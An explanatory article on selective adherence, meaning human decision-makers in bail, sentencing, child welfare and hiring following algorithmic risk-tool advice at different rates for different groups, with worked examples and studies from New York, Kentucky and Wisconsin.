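# Selective adherence: when people follow algorithmic advice differently for different groups

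## What selective adherence is and why it matters

Selective adherence occurs when people follow an algorithm's advice at different rates for different groups. Courts, child welfare agencies and employers often use an algorithm to produce a risk score or recommendation and let a person make the final decision. Most research on algorithmic fairness examines the algorithm alone, but selective adherence arises afterward, when a judge, hotline worker or recruiter decides what to do with the output. It can make decisions unfair even when the algorithm has passed a fairness test.

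Suppose that in 2012 police in Kentucky arrest two people, one white and one Black. Each has another case pending and an earlier misdemeanor conviction, and nothing else on the state's risk checklist counts against either of them. The checklist, reproduced in *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025), adds seven points for a pending case and two for prior misdemeanor convictions, so both defendants score 9 out of a possible 24, which is "moderate risk". State law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. A judge hears both cases by telephone and releases the white defendant as recommended. The judge requires money bail from the Black defendant after saying "flight risk" to the court employee on the line, which is reason enough to set the recommendation aside.

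The pair is hypothetical, but Kentucky did use this procedure. A single pair proves little, since the judge may have heard something about the second defendant that the checklist omits. A pattern over many cases is harder to explain that way. The Intercept (2020) described a 2019 study in which Kentucky judges overrode moderate scores to set cash bail more often for Black defendants than for white ones. The economist Alex Albright later compared defendants with identical scores. A draft of that work, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024), found that a lenient recommendation helped Black defendants less than white ones, mainly because judges who handled more Black defendants responded less to it.

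### From data to decision

The judge's choice is the last step in a process that Riley (2024) studied in *Overriding (In)justice* by interviewing 74 people who work in or around pretrial services, 48 of them in Virginia. There, a pretrial officer interviews the defendant in jail, records a set of risk factors and adds up the points. The total determines a risk level, which a grid combines with the type of charge to recommend release or detention. The officer may add a contrary recommendation with a written reason. The judge then decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail.

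Officers use discretion before the judge does. Riley met two officers in one agency who scored employment differently, one requiring 20 hours of work a week and the other 30. Another officer described changing answers in borderline cases to see whether the recommendation changed. The recorded facts of two defendants with the same score may therefore differ for reasons unrelated to the defendants, and a count of judges' overrides will miss those that officers already made when recording answers.

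Algorithmic advice is either a prediction, such as the chance that a defendant will miss a court date, or a recommendation to take a particular action. Someone has to choose the rule that turns predictions into recommendations. Albright (2025), the later version of *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, treats that choice as a value judgment because many different recommendations fit the same predictions. Kentucky's legislature, for example, recommended lenient bail for every score below 14. That covered about 90 percent of cases, although judges had been granting such bail in only 32 percent. A cut-off of 4 would have matched existing practice without changing anyone's score.

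This distinction determines what can count as an override, meaning a final decision that departs from the advice. If a judge sees only a score, an analyst has to pick a threshold before counting overrides, and a different threshold would give a different override rate. Kentucky's law set no recommendation for high-risk defendants, so no decision about them was an override in the strict sense. Adherence means a final decision that matches the advice, whether or not the advice influenced it. A judge who is advised to release a defendant and does so has adhered, even if the judge would have released the defendant anyway.

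Overrides differ by field. In bail, a harsh override imposes money bail or detention on someone the tool recommended for release, and a lenient override does the reverse. In child welfare, a hotline worker decides whether to "screen in" a report of possible neglect or abuse, which opens an investigation. The worker overrides the tool by screening in a report it rates as low-risk or closing one it rates as high-risk. Which of these is harsh depends on whose interests one considers. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) point out in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* that agencies must protect children and also avoid overburdening one group with harmful interventions. In hiring, the advice concerns a benefit, and a recruiter overrides it by passing over a recommended candidate or contacting someone the tool left out. Recruiters can also follow advice to different degrees, and *Human, Algorithm,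 or Both?* (2026) distinguishes between the candidates they view, click on and contact.

### Two definitions, and three things they exclude

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, originally defined selective adherence narrowly, as a tendency to adopt algorithmic advice when it matches stereotypes about the person concerned, such as a prediction of high risk for a member of a negatively stereotyped minority. They derived the idea from research on motivated reasoning, which finds that people give more weight to information that fits what they already believe. They expected the same tendency with advice from human experts, but suspected that algorithms might make it worse, because people can feel permitted to act on a prejudice when a seemingly neutral number supports it. In their Dutch experiments, citizens showed the stereotype pattern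 but civil servants did not.

Selective adherence can also be defined more broadly, as following the same advice at different rates for different groups, whatever the reason. This definition is more useful for an audit because it doesn't require evidence of a stereotype or of how people made their decisions. The adherence gap is the difference between those rates. *Rethinking Algorithmic Fairness for Human-AI Collaboration* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2023) uses "selective compliance" in nearly this way. Its examples include judges in Virginia who were more lenient towards young defendants than the state's risk tool advised. This produced an adherence gap by age that can be explained without a hostile stereotype. The broad definition also covers the Kentucky finding, where much of the gap came from differences between judges, and any one judge might have treated all defendants alike.

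Adherence has to be compared on the same advice because an overall average can hide differences between groups. Suppose judges follow 80 percent of release recommendations and 60 percent of detention recommendations for white defendants, and the reverse for Black defendants. If each group receives equal numbers of both, overall adherence is 70 percent for each group. Yet judges override release advice twice as often for Black defendants as for white defendants, and detention advice half as often. This is the pattern the narrow definition predicts, and an analyst can see it only by separating the two kinds of advice. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, observed a similar pattern in an experiment with laypeople. When the defendant was Black, participants more readily raised their risk estimates at the algorithm's suggestion and more often departed from the algorithm towards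 higher risk.

Automation bias, unlike selective adherence, means deferring to automated advice despite contrary evidence, whatever group the person concerned belongs to. Green and Chen describe two forms: failing to notice the system's errors, and following its advice without considering information that contradicts it. Algorithm aversion is a general reluctance to use algorithmic advice. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) traces the idea to experiments in which people discounted an algorithm's forecasts after seeing it err, even though it still outperformed the human alternative. In *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) objects that such experiments neglected the organisations in which people use these tools.

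Both concepts concern how much people rely on algorithms overall, while selective adherence is a difference between groups. If a court accepted nearly all advice, there would be little room for such a difference. There is much more room in American courts. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the research and found frequent overrides and no sign that judges treat risk tools as a shortcut.

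Finally, bias inside the model exists before anybody reads the advice. It can come from records of past discrimination, measurement errors, or data with too few members of some group. It can also coexist with human bias. According to *An assessment of racial disparities in pretrial decision-making using misclassification models* (2023), Virginia's pretrial tool misclassified Black defendants more often than white defendants, and judicial officers did so to a greater extent than the tool.

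### Fairness of the tool and fairness of the decisions

An evaluator can apply the usual fairness measures to the tool's advice or to the final decisions, and the results may differ. In a bail case, D = 1 means the person is detained, and Y = 1 means the person would miss court or be rearrested if released. A is the person's group, and S is the score.

- The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the decision, P(D = 1 | A).
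- The false positive rate is the share detained among people who would have caused no problem, P(D = 1 | Y = 0, A).
- The false negative rate is the share released among people who would have failed, P(D = 0 | Y = 1, A).
- Equal opportunity requires that people who merit a benefit have the same chance of it in every group. For a loan, that means equal approval rates among those who would repay. In bail the benefit is release, so the condition becomes equal values of P(D = 0 | Y = 0, A), which is the same as equal false positive rates.
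- Same-score disparity is the difference between groups in P(D = 1 | S, A), the detention rate among people with one and the same score.

An invented example shows how much a judge's decisions can differ from a tool's recommendations. Groups A and B each contain 100 defendants, of whom 30 would fail if released. In each group, the tool recommends detention for 18 of those 30 and for 14 of the other 70. The judge follows all the advice for group A. For group B, the judge follows every detention recommendation but overrides a quarter of the 68 release recommendations, detaining 3 more people who would have failed and 14 who would not have.

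| Measure | Tool's advice, either group | Final decisions, group A | Final decisions, group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate (detention) | 32% | 32% | 49% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 40% | 40% | 30% |
| Release among those who would not fail | 80% | 80% | 60% |
| Detention despite a release recommendation | 0% | 0% | 25% |

The tool treats the two groups identically. After the judge's overrides, people in group B who would have caused no problem are twice as likely to be jailed as their counterparts in group A. The false negative rate is lower for group B, so an evaluator who counted only missed failures would conclude that the judge had done better with that group.

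The example makes fairness easier for the tool to achieve, because both groups reoffend at the same rate. When these rates differ, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain, a tool generally cannot both equalise its error rates across groups and ensure that the people it labels high-risk reoffend equally often in each group, which is known as predictive parity. A tool with a reputation for fairness has usually passed one of several tests. In American validation studies, that test is mostly predictive parity, and researchers report error rates by group less often.

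Same-score disparity is useful for studying overrides because a tool that applies one threshold to everybody produces none, so any disparity must come from the people and rules around it. But the measure assumes that a given score means the same risk in every group. If the score overstates one group's risk, a decision-maker who treats everyone with the same score alike will still treat that group differently from other people at the same risk.

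When staff follow a fair tool more often for one group than another, the gap between the groups can also end up wider than it was without the tool. Ge and colleagues model the final decision as the tool's recommendation when the human complies and the human's own decision otherwise. Suppose loan officers working alone approve 60 percent of creditworthy applicants in one group and 50 percent in another, and a new tool recommends approval for 80 percent in both. If the officers follow it only for the first group, the approval rates become 80 and 50 percent. The gap grows from 10 points to 30, even though the tool satisfies equal opportunity. Nobody in the second group is worse off than before, which is partly why this result is easy to miss.

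### When uneven adherence is justified

An adherence gap does not by itself show that anyone acted wrongly. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that a tool that treats female offenders like male ones can overstate women's risk of reoffending. If it did, a judge who overrode its harsh advice more often for women would show an adherence gap by gender, but would make more accurate decisions than a judge who followed the tool equally for everyone and so repeated its error.

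Decision-makers may also know things the tool does not. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi divide what a judge perceives into recorded facts that the algorithm also has, relevant facts that it lacks, and noise such as demeanour or the judge's own fatigue. An override based on relevant facts can improve a decision, while one based on noise tends to make it worse, and court records seldom show which of the two led to the override. The reasons officers gave Riley were similarly mixed. One recommended jail for homeless daily heroin users because of a fear that they would die if released, which the tool is not designed to predict. That reason may be mistaken, but it concerns the defendant's welfare. Another opposed bail in rape cases so that the pretrial office would not be blamed for any new crime, a reason that mainly protects the agency.

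In child welfare, human departures from algorithmic advice have narrowed a racial disparity in one case, and access to such advice has narrowed one in another. Pruss cites research in which Pennsylvania call screeners produced a smaller gap between Black and white children than their screening tool's advice would have produced alone, because they adjusted for the tool's limitations. In a field experiment elsewhere, *Better Together?* (2025) found that giving workers access to a tool lowered investigation rates for lower-risk Black children to about those of other children. Neither a high adherence rate nor a low one can therefore serve as a general standard of fairness.

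Whether a particular gap is unfair depends first on what the final decisions are compared with. An evaluator can compare them with decisions by staff who don't have the tool, or with what the tool would have done alone, and the answers may conflict. Kentucky's lenient recommendations look like progress compared with the old bail practice, but they look like a new source of inequality compared with what would happen if judges always followed them. The evaluator must also decide whether to measure the gap across the whole state or within each judge's cases, where it may shrink or disappear, because that changes who can correct it.

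The last choice is which outcome to measure. Rearrest partly reflects where police spend their time, so Dyevre and Shahvaroughi trust measures such as missed court dates more. Neither measure captures the harm detention does to the person detained. In 2018 a judge in Fayette County, Kentucky, set bail at $7,500 for a defendant who could not pay it and spent 83 days in jail before trial. McKay observes that a mistaken release becomes visible when the defendant misses a hearing or commits a crime, but no one can see whether a person held in jail would have come back to court.

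## Measuring how often advice is followed for each group

Measuring selective adherence requires one row of data for every decision, including those that matched the advice. Each row should contain the advice as the decision-maker saw it, the score behind it, the final decision, any stated reason, the decision-maker's identity, the date and time, and the group of the person the decision is about.

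Each decision must be compared with the advice the judge or screener received at the time, because agencies revise their tools. New York City changed both the scoring and the recommendation rules of its pretrial tool in late 2019. An evaluator who rescored older cases with the new rules would count overrides of advice that nobody had given. Dates also matter because adherence can change quickly. *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* (Goh, Rempel and Weill, 2025) cites earlier research on violent felony cases in which the city's judges followed 44 percent of release recommendations before the pandemic arrived in March 2020, and 33 percent in the last quarter of that year. If a larger share of one group's cases came late in the year, adherence for that group would look lower even if judges treated both groups alike on every date.

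The file should keep decisions in their original categories. A New York judge can order release on recognizance (the defendant goes home on a promise to return, without bail or supervision), supervised release, bail, or detention without bail. The measured adherence rate depends on whether supervised release counts as following advice to release. It also depends on how people are assigned to groups. Goh and colleagues count anyone of Hispanic ethnicity as Hispanic, whereas the agency that runs the tool counts Black Hispanic people as Black in its validation study.

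Researchers also need to count the cases that received no advice, because an adherence rate covers only the people the tool scored. The New York agency interviews people held in the courthouse before their first hearing, so it never scores those whom police send home with a ticket to appear later. In 2022, police sent home 24 percent of people charged with misdemeanours or the lowest class of felony in this way.

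### The override table

The evaluator then counts, separately for each group, how often each recommendation was followed by each decision. In this invented example, each group has 1,000 defendants, and the tool recommends release for 700 of them and detention for 300.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Release advice, judge releases | 630 | 525 |
| Release advice, judge detains (harsh override) | 70 | 175 |
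| Detention advice, judge detains | 180 | 255 |
| Detention advice, judge releases (lenient override) | 120 | 45 |
| Release advice followed | 90% | 75% |
| Detention advice followed | 60% | 85% |
| All advice followed | 81% | 78% |
| Defendants released | 75% | 57% |

Judges override the tool 190 times for group A and 220 times for group B, so overall adherence differs by only 3 points. But most of the overrides for group A are lenient, and most for group B are harsh. The tool would have released 700 people from each group. On net, overrides add 50 releases for group A and remove 130 for group B.

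The table also makes it possible to divide the 18-point gap in release rates between the two kinds of advice. Let r be the share of a group that the tool recommends for release, f the share of those people whom judges release, and l the share released despite detention advice. The group's release rate is then

rf + (1 − r)l.

Since r is 0.7 for both groups, the gap is

0.7 × (0.90 − 0.75) + 0.3 × (0.40 − 0.15) = 0.105 + 0.075 = 0.18.

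Uneven adherence to release advice accounts for 10.5 points of the gap, and uneven adherence to detention advice accounts for 7.5. Adherence differs more between the groups on detention advice (25 points) than on release advice (15 points), but the difference on detention advice contributes less to the gap because the tool gives that advice less often. If a court got its judges to follow release advice equally often for both groups and changed nothing else, 7.5 points of the gap would remain.

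Real tools seldom give two groups the same mix of advice, and when the mix differs, the gap has a third part. The evaluator uses the average of the two groups' values of r as the weight in the formula above, then adds the difference in r multiplied by the average f minus the average l. Suppose the tool recommended release for only 600 people in group B and judges followed each kind of advice at the same rates as before. Group B's release rate would fall to 51 percent and the gap would grow to 24 points: 9.75 from release advice, 8.75 from detention advice and 5.5 from the tool's own recommendations. Using one group's share as the weight instead of the average would move some points from one part to another, so an audit should state which weights it used.

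This arithmetic doesn't show why a gap exists. Release advice usually covers a range of scores, and the people in group B who received it may have had worse scores than those in group A. The evaluator therefore compares people with the same score. At each score s, the evaluator takes the difference in adherence, F_A(s) − F_B(s), then averages these differences using one set of weights for both groups, such as the share of all defendants at each score. A regression can make the same comparison while also adjusting for other facts about the case.

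*Ghosting the Machine* cites research in Virginia that compared defendants with the same risk score and found that judges using the tool sentenced Black defendants more harshly than others. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the research found that age, marital status, employment and race all predicted departures from the tool's advice, but only race was associated with harsher sentences.

### New York City, 2021–2023

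Goh and colleagues at the Data Collaborative for Justice, a research group, applied this kind of analysis to 251,917 cases in New York City's criminal courts. The city's tool scores how likely a person is to attend court from 0 to 25, where higher scores mean a person is more likely to attend. It then recommends release on recognizance, recommends against it, or advises the judge to consider all options. Only 4 percent of people received the advice to consider all options, and any decision was consistent with it. For the other two recommendations, the researchers counted a decision as aligned if the judge ordered release on recognizance when the tool recommended it, or ordered anything else when the tool recommended against it.

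| Charge | Release advice followed | Advice against release followed |
|---|---|---|
| Violent felony | 30% | 96% |
| Nonviolent felony | 51% | 89% |
| Misdemeanour | 83% | 75% |

In felony cases the judges were much harsher than the tool. They nearly always followed it when it rated a defendant high risk, but often overrode it when it rated a defendant low risk. *Pretrial risk assessment instruments in practice* describes a similar tendency in a large county in the southeastern United States, where judges often chose more punitive conditions than the tool recommended, particularly for Black and Latino defendants.

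New York's tool made almost identical recommendations across racial groups. Among people charged with violent felonies, it recommended release for 78 percent of Black and Hispanic people and 77 percent of white people. Judges' responses to those recommendations differed considerably by race. In the table below, the supervised release figures are what remains after subtracting the other two.

| Decision after release advice, violent felonies | Black | Hispanic | White |
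|---|---|---|---|
| Release on recognizance | 26% | 32% | 43% |
| Supervised release | 30% | 29% | 28% |
| Bail or detention | 44% | 39% | 29% |

Judges used supervised release at nearly the same rate for Black and white defendants, so the disparity was almost entirely between release without conditions and bail or detention. The Black–white gap is 17 points if any condition counts as an override and 15 points if only bail or detention does. Because the tool recommended release for a little over three-quarters of both groups, the 17-point adherence gap accounts for about 13 points of the difference in release on recognizance among everyone charged with a violent felony. Goh and colleagues give the racial breakdown only for release advice. For violent felonies that omission matters little, because judges followed 96 percent of the advice against release, which left few lenient overrides that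 could differ by race.

The recommendation covers people with quite different scores, and judges responded to those differences. In violent felony cases, they followed release advice for 39 percent of people with the top score of 25, 29 percent of those with 23 or 24, and 17 percent of those with 19 to 22. Suppose they applied these rates to everyone, but two groups had different scores. In the first group, 70 percent of people scored 25, 15 percent scored 23 or 24, and 15 percent scored 19 to 22. In the second, those shares were 40, 20 and 40 percent. Adherence would be about 34 percent for the first group and 28 percent for the second, a 6-point gap even though judges treated people with the same score alike. A gap under Kentucky's broad lenient recommendation could be mistaken for unequal treatment in the same way.

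However, scores cannot fully explain the differences in adherence between racial groups in New York. Judges followed the advice for 39 percent of people with the top score. If they had treated all races alike at every score, no group's overall rate could have been higher than that, but the rate for white people was 43 percent.

Goh and colleagues also used regression to adjust for charge, criminal history, housing, borough, year and other characteristics. This reduced the Black–white gap in violent felony cases from 17 points to 9 for release on recognizance, and from 15 to 6 for bail or detention. Across all charges, the adjusted gap in release was only 3 points, so an audit that pooled felonies with misdemeanours would have missed most of the gap in violent felony cases. The adjusted gender gap was larger than the racial gap, with women charged with violent felonies 17 points more likely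 than men to get the recommended release.

The racial gap shrinks after adjustment, which the researchers attribute to judges giving too much weight to criminal history and unstable housing, both of which the tool has already counted. This explanation has some support, since judges followed release advice only about half as often for people with no current address as for people with long-standing ones. But the regression also adjusted for charge and borough, and adherence varied widely by charge. Judges followed release advice in 48 percent of violent assault cases and 11 percent of cases involving firearms or other weapons. If Black defendants faced weapons charges more often, adjusting for charge would also shrink the gap, so comparing the figures before and after adjustment cannot separate the two explanations. The data contained only broad charge categories, one of which combined robbery,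 sex offences, homicide and kidnapping.

It is harder to tell whether the overrides were mistaken. New York law allows bail only to secure a person's return to court. Among people charged with violent felonies whom the tool recommended for release and who were free before trial, 92 percent attended every court date. That suggests many of the overrides were unnecessary, but it is weaker evidence about the people judges kept in jail, who might have missed more court dates. The law also requires judges to consider some factors that the tool omits, including any history of using or possessing firearms. The remaining 9 points could reflect such factors, racial bias, or both.

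In earlier research on the city, the economists Arnold, Dobbie and Hull dealt with unrecorded facts differently. They used the nearly random assignment of judges to estimate the average risk of pretrial misconduct for each race, and attributed two-thirds of the difference in release rates between white and Black defendants to judges' release decisions. This strengthens the case that judges' choices produced much of the disparity, though the study looked at release decisions in general, not at how judges responded to the tool.

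### What adjustment can conceal

Adjusting for more characteristics doesn't always make an assessment of fairness more accurate, and a bail study in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, shows why. In *Creating a Path Forward to Reduce Racial Disparities*, Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2023) found that judges set money bail or ordered detention without bail for 54 percent of arrested Black people and 43 percent of arrested white people. They attributed 36 percent of the disparity to differences in charges and 37 percent to differences in criminal history, while 20 percent remained unexplained.

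Splitting the disparity into explained and unexplained parts does not reliably separate legitimate differences in treatment from discrimination. Court staff told the researchers that the main factor missing from the analysis was residential stability, so some of the unexplained part could come from judges responding to that. Some of the explained part may begin with unequal policing. In Pittsburgh, the county's largest city, 72 percent of vehicle stops in mostly Black neighbourhoods were for low-priority matters such as an expired registration or a broken light, compared with 48 percent elsewhere. More stops lead to more charges, which can become a criminal history. A judge who gives that history great weight may pass the disparity on even while treating people with identical records the same.

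An audit should report the adherence gap without adjustment, then after adjusting for the score, then after adding facts the tool already used, and finally after adding facts it lacked. If the gap shrinks only when the evaluator adds facts already in the score, judges are probably counting those facts twice. A gap that shrinks when the evaluator adds relevant information the tool lacked needs a different remedy.

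### Judges who follow release advice more often

*What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, compared judges by how often they released people whom the tool recommended for release. Fifteen percent of judges followed fewer than 40 percent of these recommendations, while 22 percent followed more than 70 percent. As in New York, judges who departed from the advice often penalised criminal history and the seriousness of the charge more heavily than the tool did. Characteristics such as a judge's age and previous occupation helped predict adherence, but half of the variation between judges remained unexplained.

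High-adherence judges released more than three times as many defendants as low-adherence judges, but the recidivism rate was no different. The researchers measured recidivism among all defendants assigned to each group of judges. This is a better comparison than looking only at those released, because strict judges presumably release only the people they consider least risky. Racial disparities in detention were also smaller among judges who followed the advice more. The RAND team concludes that if low-adherence judges followed the advice more often, more people could go free and disparities would fall, without harm to public safety.

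That conclusion is plausible, but it depends on the judges having had similar defendants. Advancing Pretrial's *Pretrial Research Highlights in 2024* describes the methods as descriptive statistics and regression, which can adjust for recorded differences between caseloads but not for unrecorded ones. The measure also counts a judge as following release advice whenever they release the person, so a judge who released everyone would score 100 percent even without reading the recommendations.

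Much the same applies to racial disparities. Suppose a strict judge follows release advice for 50 percent of one group and 30 percent of another, while a lenient judge follows it for 96 and 92 percent. The gap is 20 points for the strict judge and 4 for the lenient one, partly because the lenient judge detains too few people for the gap to be large. The RAND results are good evidence that some judges detain many people unnecessarily, but weaker evidence that the tool made the other judges fairer. Adherence to detention advice would help distinguish judges who rely on the tool from those who are simply lenient, since only judges who rely on it should follow that advice too.

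### Overrides that nobody logs

Some agencies ask staff to complete a form or give a reason when they depart from the advice. These records help explain why people override a tool, but they are a poor way to count how often it happens, because a judge who never looked at the recommendation may not realise there is anything to report. Goh and colleagues similarly point out that low alignment in New York does not prove that judges considered the tool and rejected it, since some may have decided without consulting it.

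Staff can also log overrides more consistently for one group than for another. In the earlier example, judges detained 70 people from group A and 175 from group B against release advice. Suppose they completed an override form for 80 percent of the group A cases and 40 percent of the group B cases, perhaps because detaining someone from group B seemed too ordinary to need explaining. The log would contain 56 harsh overrides for group A and 70 for group B, or 8 and 10 percent of each group's release recommendations. The true rates are 10 and 25 percent, so the gap in the log would be 2 points instead of 15, and the missing cases are the ones an auditor most needs to examine. Comparing the advice with the final decision in every case avoids this problem, and the log can then supply reasons where staff gave them.

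### Agreement without influence

Even a complete override table cannot show whether the advice affected anyone. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest demonstration of this by analysing a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. The tool recommended release or cash bail in all 1,891 cases, but the judge received the recommendation in only about half of them, chosen at random. The other cases show how often the judge agreed with the recommendation without seeing it.

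| Tool's recommendation | Judge agreed without seeing it | Judge agreed after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 85% (510 of 599) | 89% (543 of 613) |
| Cash bail | 43% (149 of 344) | 52% (173 of 335) |
| Either | 69.9% (659 of 943) | 75.5% (716 of 948) |

An observational study would have had only the data in the right-hand column and might have reported that the judge followed three-quarters of the recommendations. Most of that agreement would have occurred without the advice, since showing it to the judge raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0. The overrides also went in the opposite direction from those in New York. This judge was usually more lenient than the tool and rejected about half of its recommendations for cash bail even after seeing them.

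The same problem affects comparisons between groups. In the invented example, judges followed release advice for 90 percent of group A and 75 percent of group B. If they would have released 88 and 75 percent of these people without the tool, the advice helped group A slightly and group B not at all, widening the gap from 13 points to 15. But if they would have released 85 and 50 percent, the advice helped group B far more and narrowed the gap from 35 points to 15. The override table is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires evidence of what judges did without the recommendation. Kentucky's records can supply this evidence because, as Albright notes, judges there received no recommendations before June 2011.

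## Estimating what advice changed in bail and sentencing courts

The effect of advice on a case is the difference between what a judge decides with it and what the same judge would have decided without it. Only one of those decisions happens, so researchers compare defendants whose judges received the advice with defendants whose judges did not. A randomised trial, such as the one in Dane County, forms these two groups by chance. Few courts have run one, and most of the evidence comes from natural experiments, in which a new law, a cut-off or an arithmetical mistake gave judges advice in some cases and not in others. Studying selective adherence requires a separate estimate of the effect for each demographic group.

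### Where the comparison comes from

The simplest design compares decisions before and after a court adopts a tool. It assumes that without the tool, decision rates would have stayed the same or continued their earlier trend, and that similar people came before the judges in both periods. These assumptions are more plausible over a short interval. Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2018), in *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, compared people booked into jail just before and just after a large Texas county began using risk scores. Judges released more people without requiring money, and fewer people stayed in jail before trial, mainly because fewer poor defendants did. Violent reoffending before trial did not rise, but there were signs of a small increase in nonviolent reoffending. Such a short comparison covers only the first weeks or months of a policy,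 when judges may be paying it unusual attention.

A difference-in-differences design adds a group that never received the advice. The researcher subtracts the change in that group from the change over the same period in the group that did receive it. The two groups may start from different rates, but the design assumes that without the advice both would have changed by the same number of percentage points. Researchers can check whether the groups moved together before the advice was introduced, but not whether they would have kept doing so without it.

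Threshold designs, also called regression discontinuity designs, compare people just above and just below a cut-off in the score. If a tool recommends release for everyone who scores below 14, then people who score 13 and 14 should be nearly alike, and a large difference in how judges decide their cases is evidence that the recommendation caused it. This works only if nothing else that matters to the judge also changes abruptly at the cut-off. The estimate applies to people near the cut-off, who may be a small and unusual part of the caseload.

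Mistakes in calculating a recommendation can also help researchers estimate its effect. Albright cites work by Bushway, Owens and Piehl on sentencing guidelines, the older tables that recommend a punishment for each combination of offence and record. Officials sometimes calculated the recommendation wrongly, and sentences moved towards the wrong figure. The estimate assumes that the errors were unrelated to the seriousness of the case.

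All of these designs measure the combined effect of everything that changed, which is often more than the advice. When the US immigration agency ICE removed release recommendations from its detention tool, its release rate fell by half, according to research by David Hausman that Albright also discusses. But the agency changed the tool's predictions at the same time, so no one can tell how much of the fall came from removing the recommendations. Kentucky is useful because its predictions stayed the same when it introduced recommendations.

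### Kentucky's 2011 reform

Kentucky had assessed defendants' risk since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed. Before June 8, 2011, pretrial officers could choose whether to tell the judge over the telephone if a defendant was low, moderate or high risk. From that date, House Bill 463 required them to report the risk level on the call and added a recommendation of lenient bail (bail without money) for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants.

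The economist Megan Stevenson published the first major study of Kentucky's reform, *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, in 2018. She found that judges changed their bail practices considerably, but the share of defendants they released before trial rose only a little. Both changes faded as judges returned to their old habits. The Intercept reported that more than half of the initial gain had gone by early 2016. A 2018 brief from the American Constitution Society found that the median judge in Kentucky overruled the lenient default about two-thirds of the time.

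A return to habit is a plausible explanation for the fading, but a simple time series cannot establish it. Kentucky replaced its risk tool in July 2013 with the Public Safety Assessment, a national instrument, so the later years combine any return to habit with the effects of a new tool. The 2011 law, which ran to about 150 pages, also made many changes beyond the advice to judges. For example, it required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many misdemeanours, which could have changed the mix of people judges saw.

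Suppose that 40 of every 100 arrested people face minor charges, and judges give lenient bail to 60 percent of them and 20 percent of everyone else. The overall rate is 36 percent. If police then make half as many arrests on minor charges, the overall rate falls to 30 percent, even though no judge has become stricter. A before-and-after study that ignored the change in policing would underestimate how much the reform had increased leniency.

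Albright excluded offences where the law called for citations. She limited the data to March 18, 2011 through June 30, 2013, when the scoring rules did not change, and kept only the first bail decision in each case. That left more than 130,000 cases. The law made recommendations for people at low or moderate risk but none for people at high risk, who served as the comparison group.

The rate of lenient bail rose by 15 percentage points from 31 percent, or by about half. (The paper's regression table gives 16 or 17 points, depending on which other facts the calculation adjusts for.) High-risk defendants received lenient bail at nearly the same rate as before, so the state's judges had not become more lenient towards everyone. The rate rose at every score that qualified for the recommendation. It rose by 14.8 points from 60 percent for people with a score of 0, and by 10.1 points from 18 percent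 for people with a score of 13.

The main weakness is the short period before the reform. The state had changed its scoring rules in March 2011, which left less than three months to check that the two groups were moving together. Albright found no sign that they were already diverging, but a gradual divergence would be hard to see in so few months.

Stevenson found a small effect on release and Albright found a large effect on bail. These findings are compatible because money bail keeps people in jail only if they don't pay it. A judge who drops a $500 requirement for someone who would have paid it has made a more lenient decision without changing whether that person is released. The studies also cover different periods, since Albright's data end in mid-2013, before most of the decline that Stevenson described.

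### Separating the recommendation from the prediction

The 15-point estimate may overstate the effect of recommendations. Some judges may not have heard risk levels before the law required officers to report them, and for those judges the reform introduced a prediction and a recommendation together. To isolate the recommendation's effect, Albright looked at the cut-off between moderate and high risk, which falls between scores of 13 and 14.

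After the reform, people just below that cut-off were 12.7 percentage points more likely to receive lenient bail than people just above it. The recommendation changed at the cut-off, but so did the label that judges heard, from "moderate" to "high". Defendants' records changed there too, with the share who had a prior felony conviction rising from about 40 to 60 percent. An ordinary threshold design would attribute the whole jump in lenient bail to the recommendation, even though these other changes may have contributed.

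The label and the felony records already changed at this cut-off before the reform, when nobody on either side had a recommendation. The jump in lenient bail was then 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting it from the later jump leaves 6.2 points for the recommendation. This difference-in-discontinuities design allows other things to change at the cut-off as long as their effects are the same size in both periods. Of people with a score of 14, 16 percent received lenient bail, so 6.2 points is an increase of roughly 40 percent.

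If some judges began hearing the label only after the reform, its effect would differ between the two periods. Albright estimated how common this was from the other cut-off, between low and moderate risk. The label changes there too, but the recommendation doesn't, since neither group had one before the reform and both have the same one after it. The jump at that cut-off was 7.9 points before the reform and 9.9 after. Dividing the first by the second suggests that judges were already using risk levels in about 80 percent of cases before the reform.

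Let R be the effect of the recommendation, L the effect of hearing "moderate" instead of "high", and F the effect of the difference in felony records, all in percentage points. Then

before the reform: 0.8L + F = 6.5

after the reform: R + L + F = 12.7

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives R = 6.2 − 0.2L. A felony record should not make judges more lenient, so L is at most 6.5 ÷ 0.8, or about 8.1, and at least zero. The recommendation therefore raised lenient bail by 4.6 to 6.2 points, or 30 to 40 percent.

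These figures are lower than those in the 2024 draft, where Albright estimated an increase of almost 50 percent before the adjustment.

| Effect on lenient bail at the moderate–high cut-off, in percentage points | 2024 draft | 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Jump after the reform | 13.7 | 12.7 |
| Jump before the reform | 6.1 | 6.5 |
| Difference | 7.6 | 6.2 |
| Adjusted for judges who had not been using risk levels | 6.2 | 4.6 to 6.2 |

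The range of 4.6 to 6.2 is less certain than it looks, because it was calculated as if the 80 percent figure were exact. That figure comes from a 2-point difference that was not statistically significant, and half of the comparison uses data from the few months before the reform. Scores are also whole numbers, so what happens at the cut-off has to be inferred from trends on either side of it.

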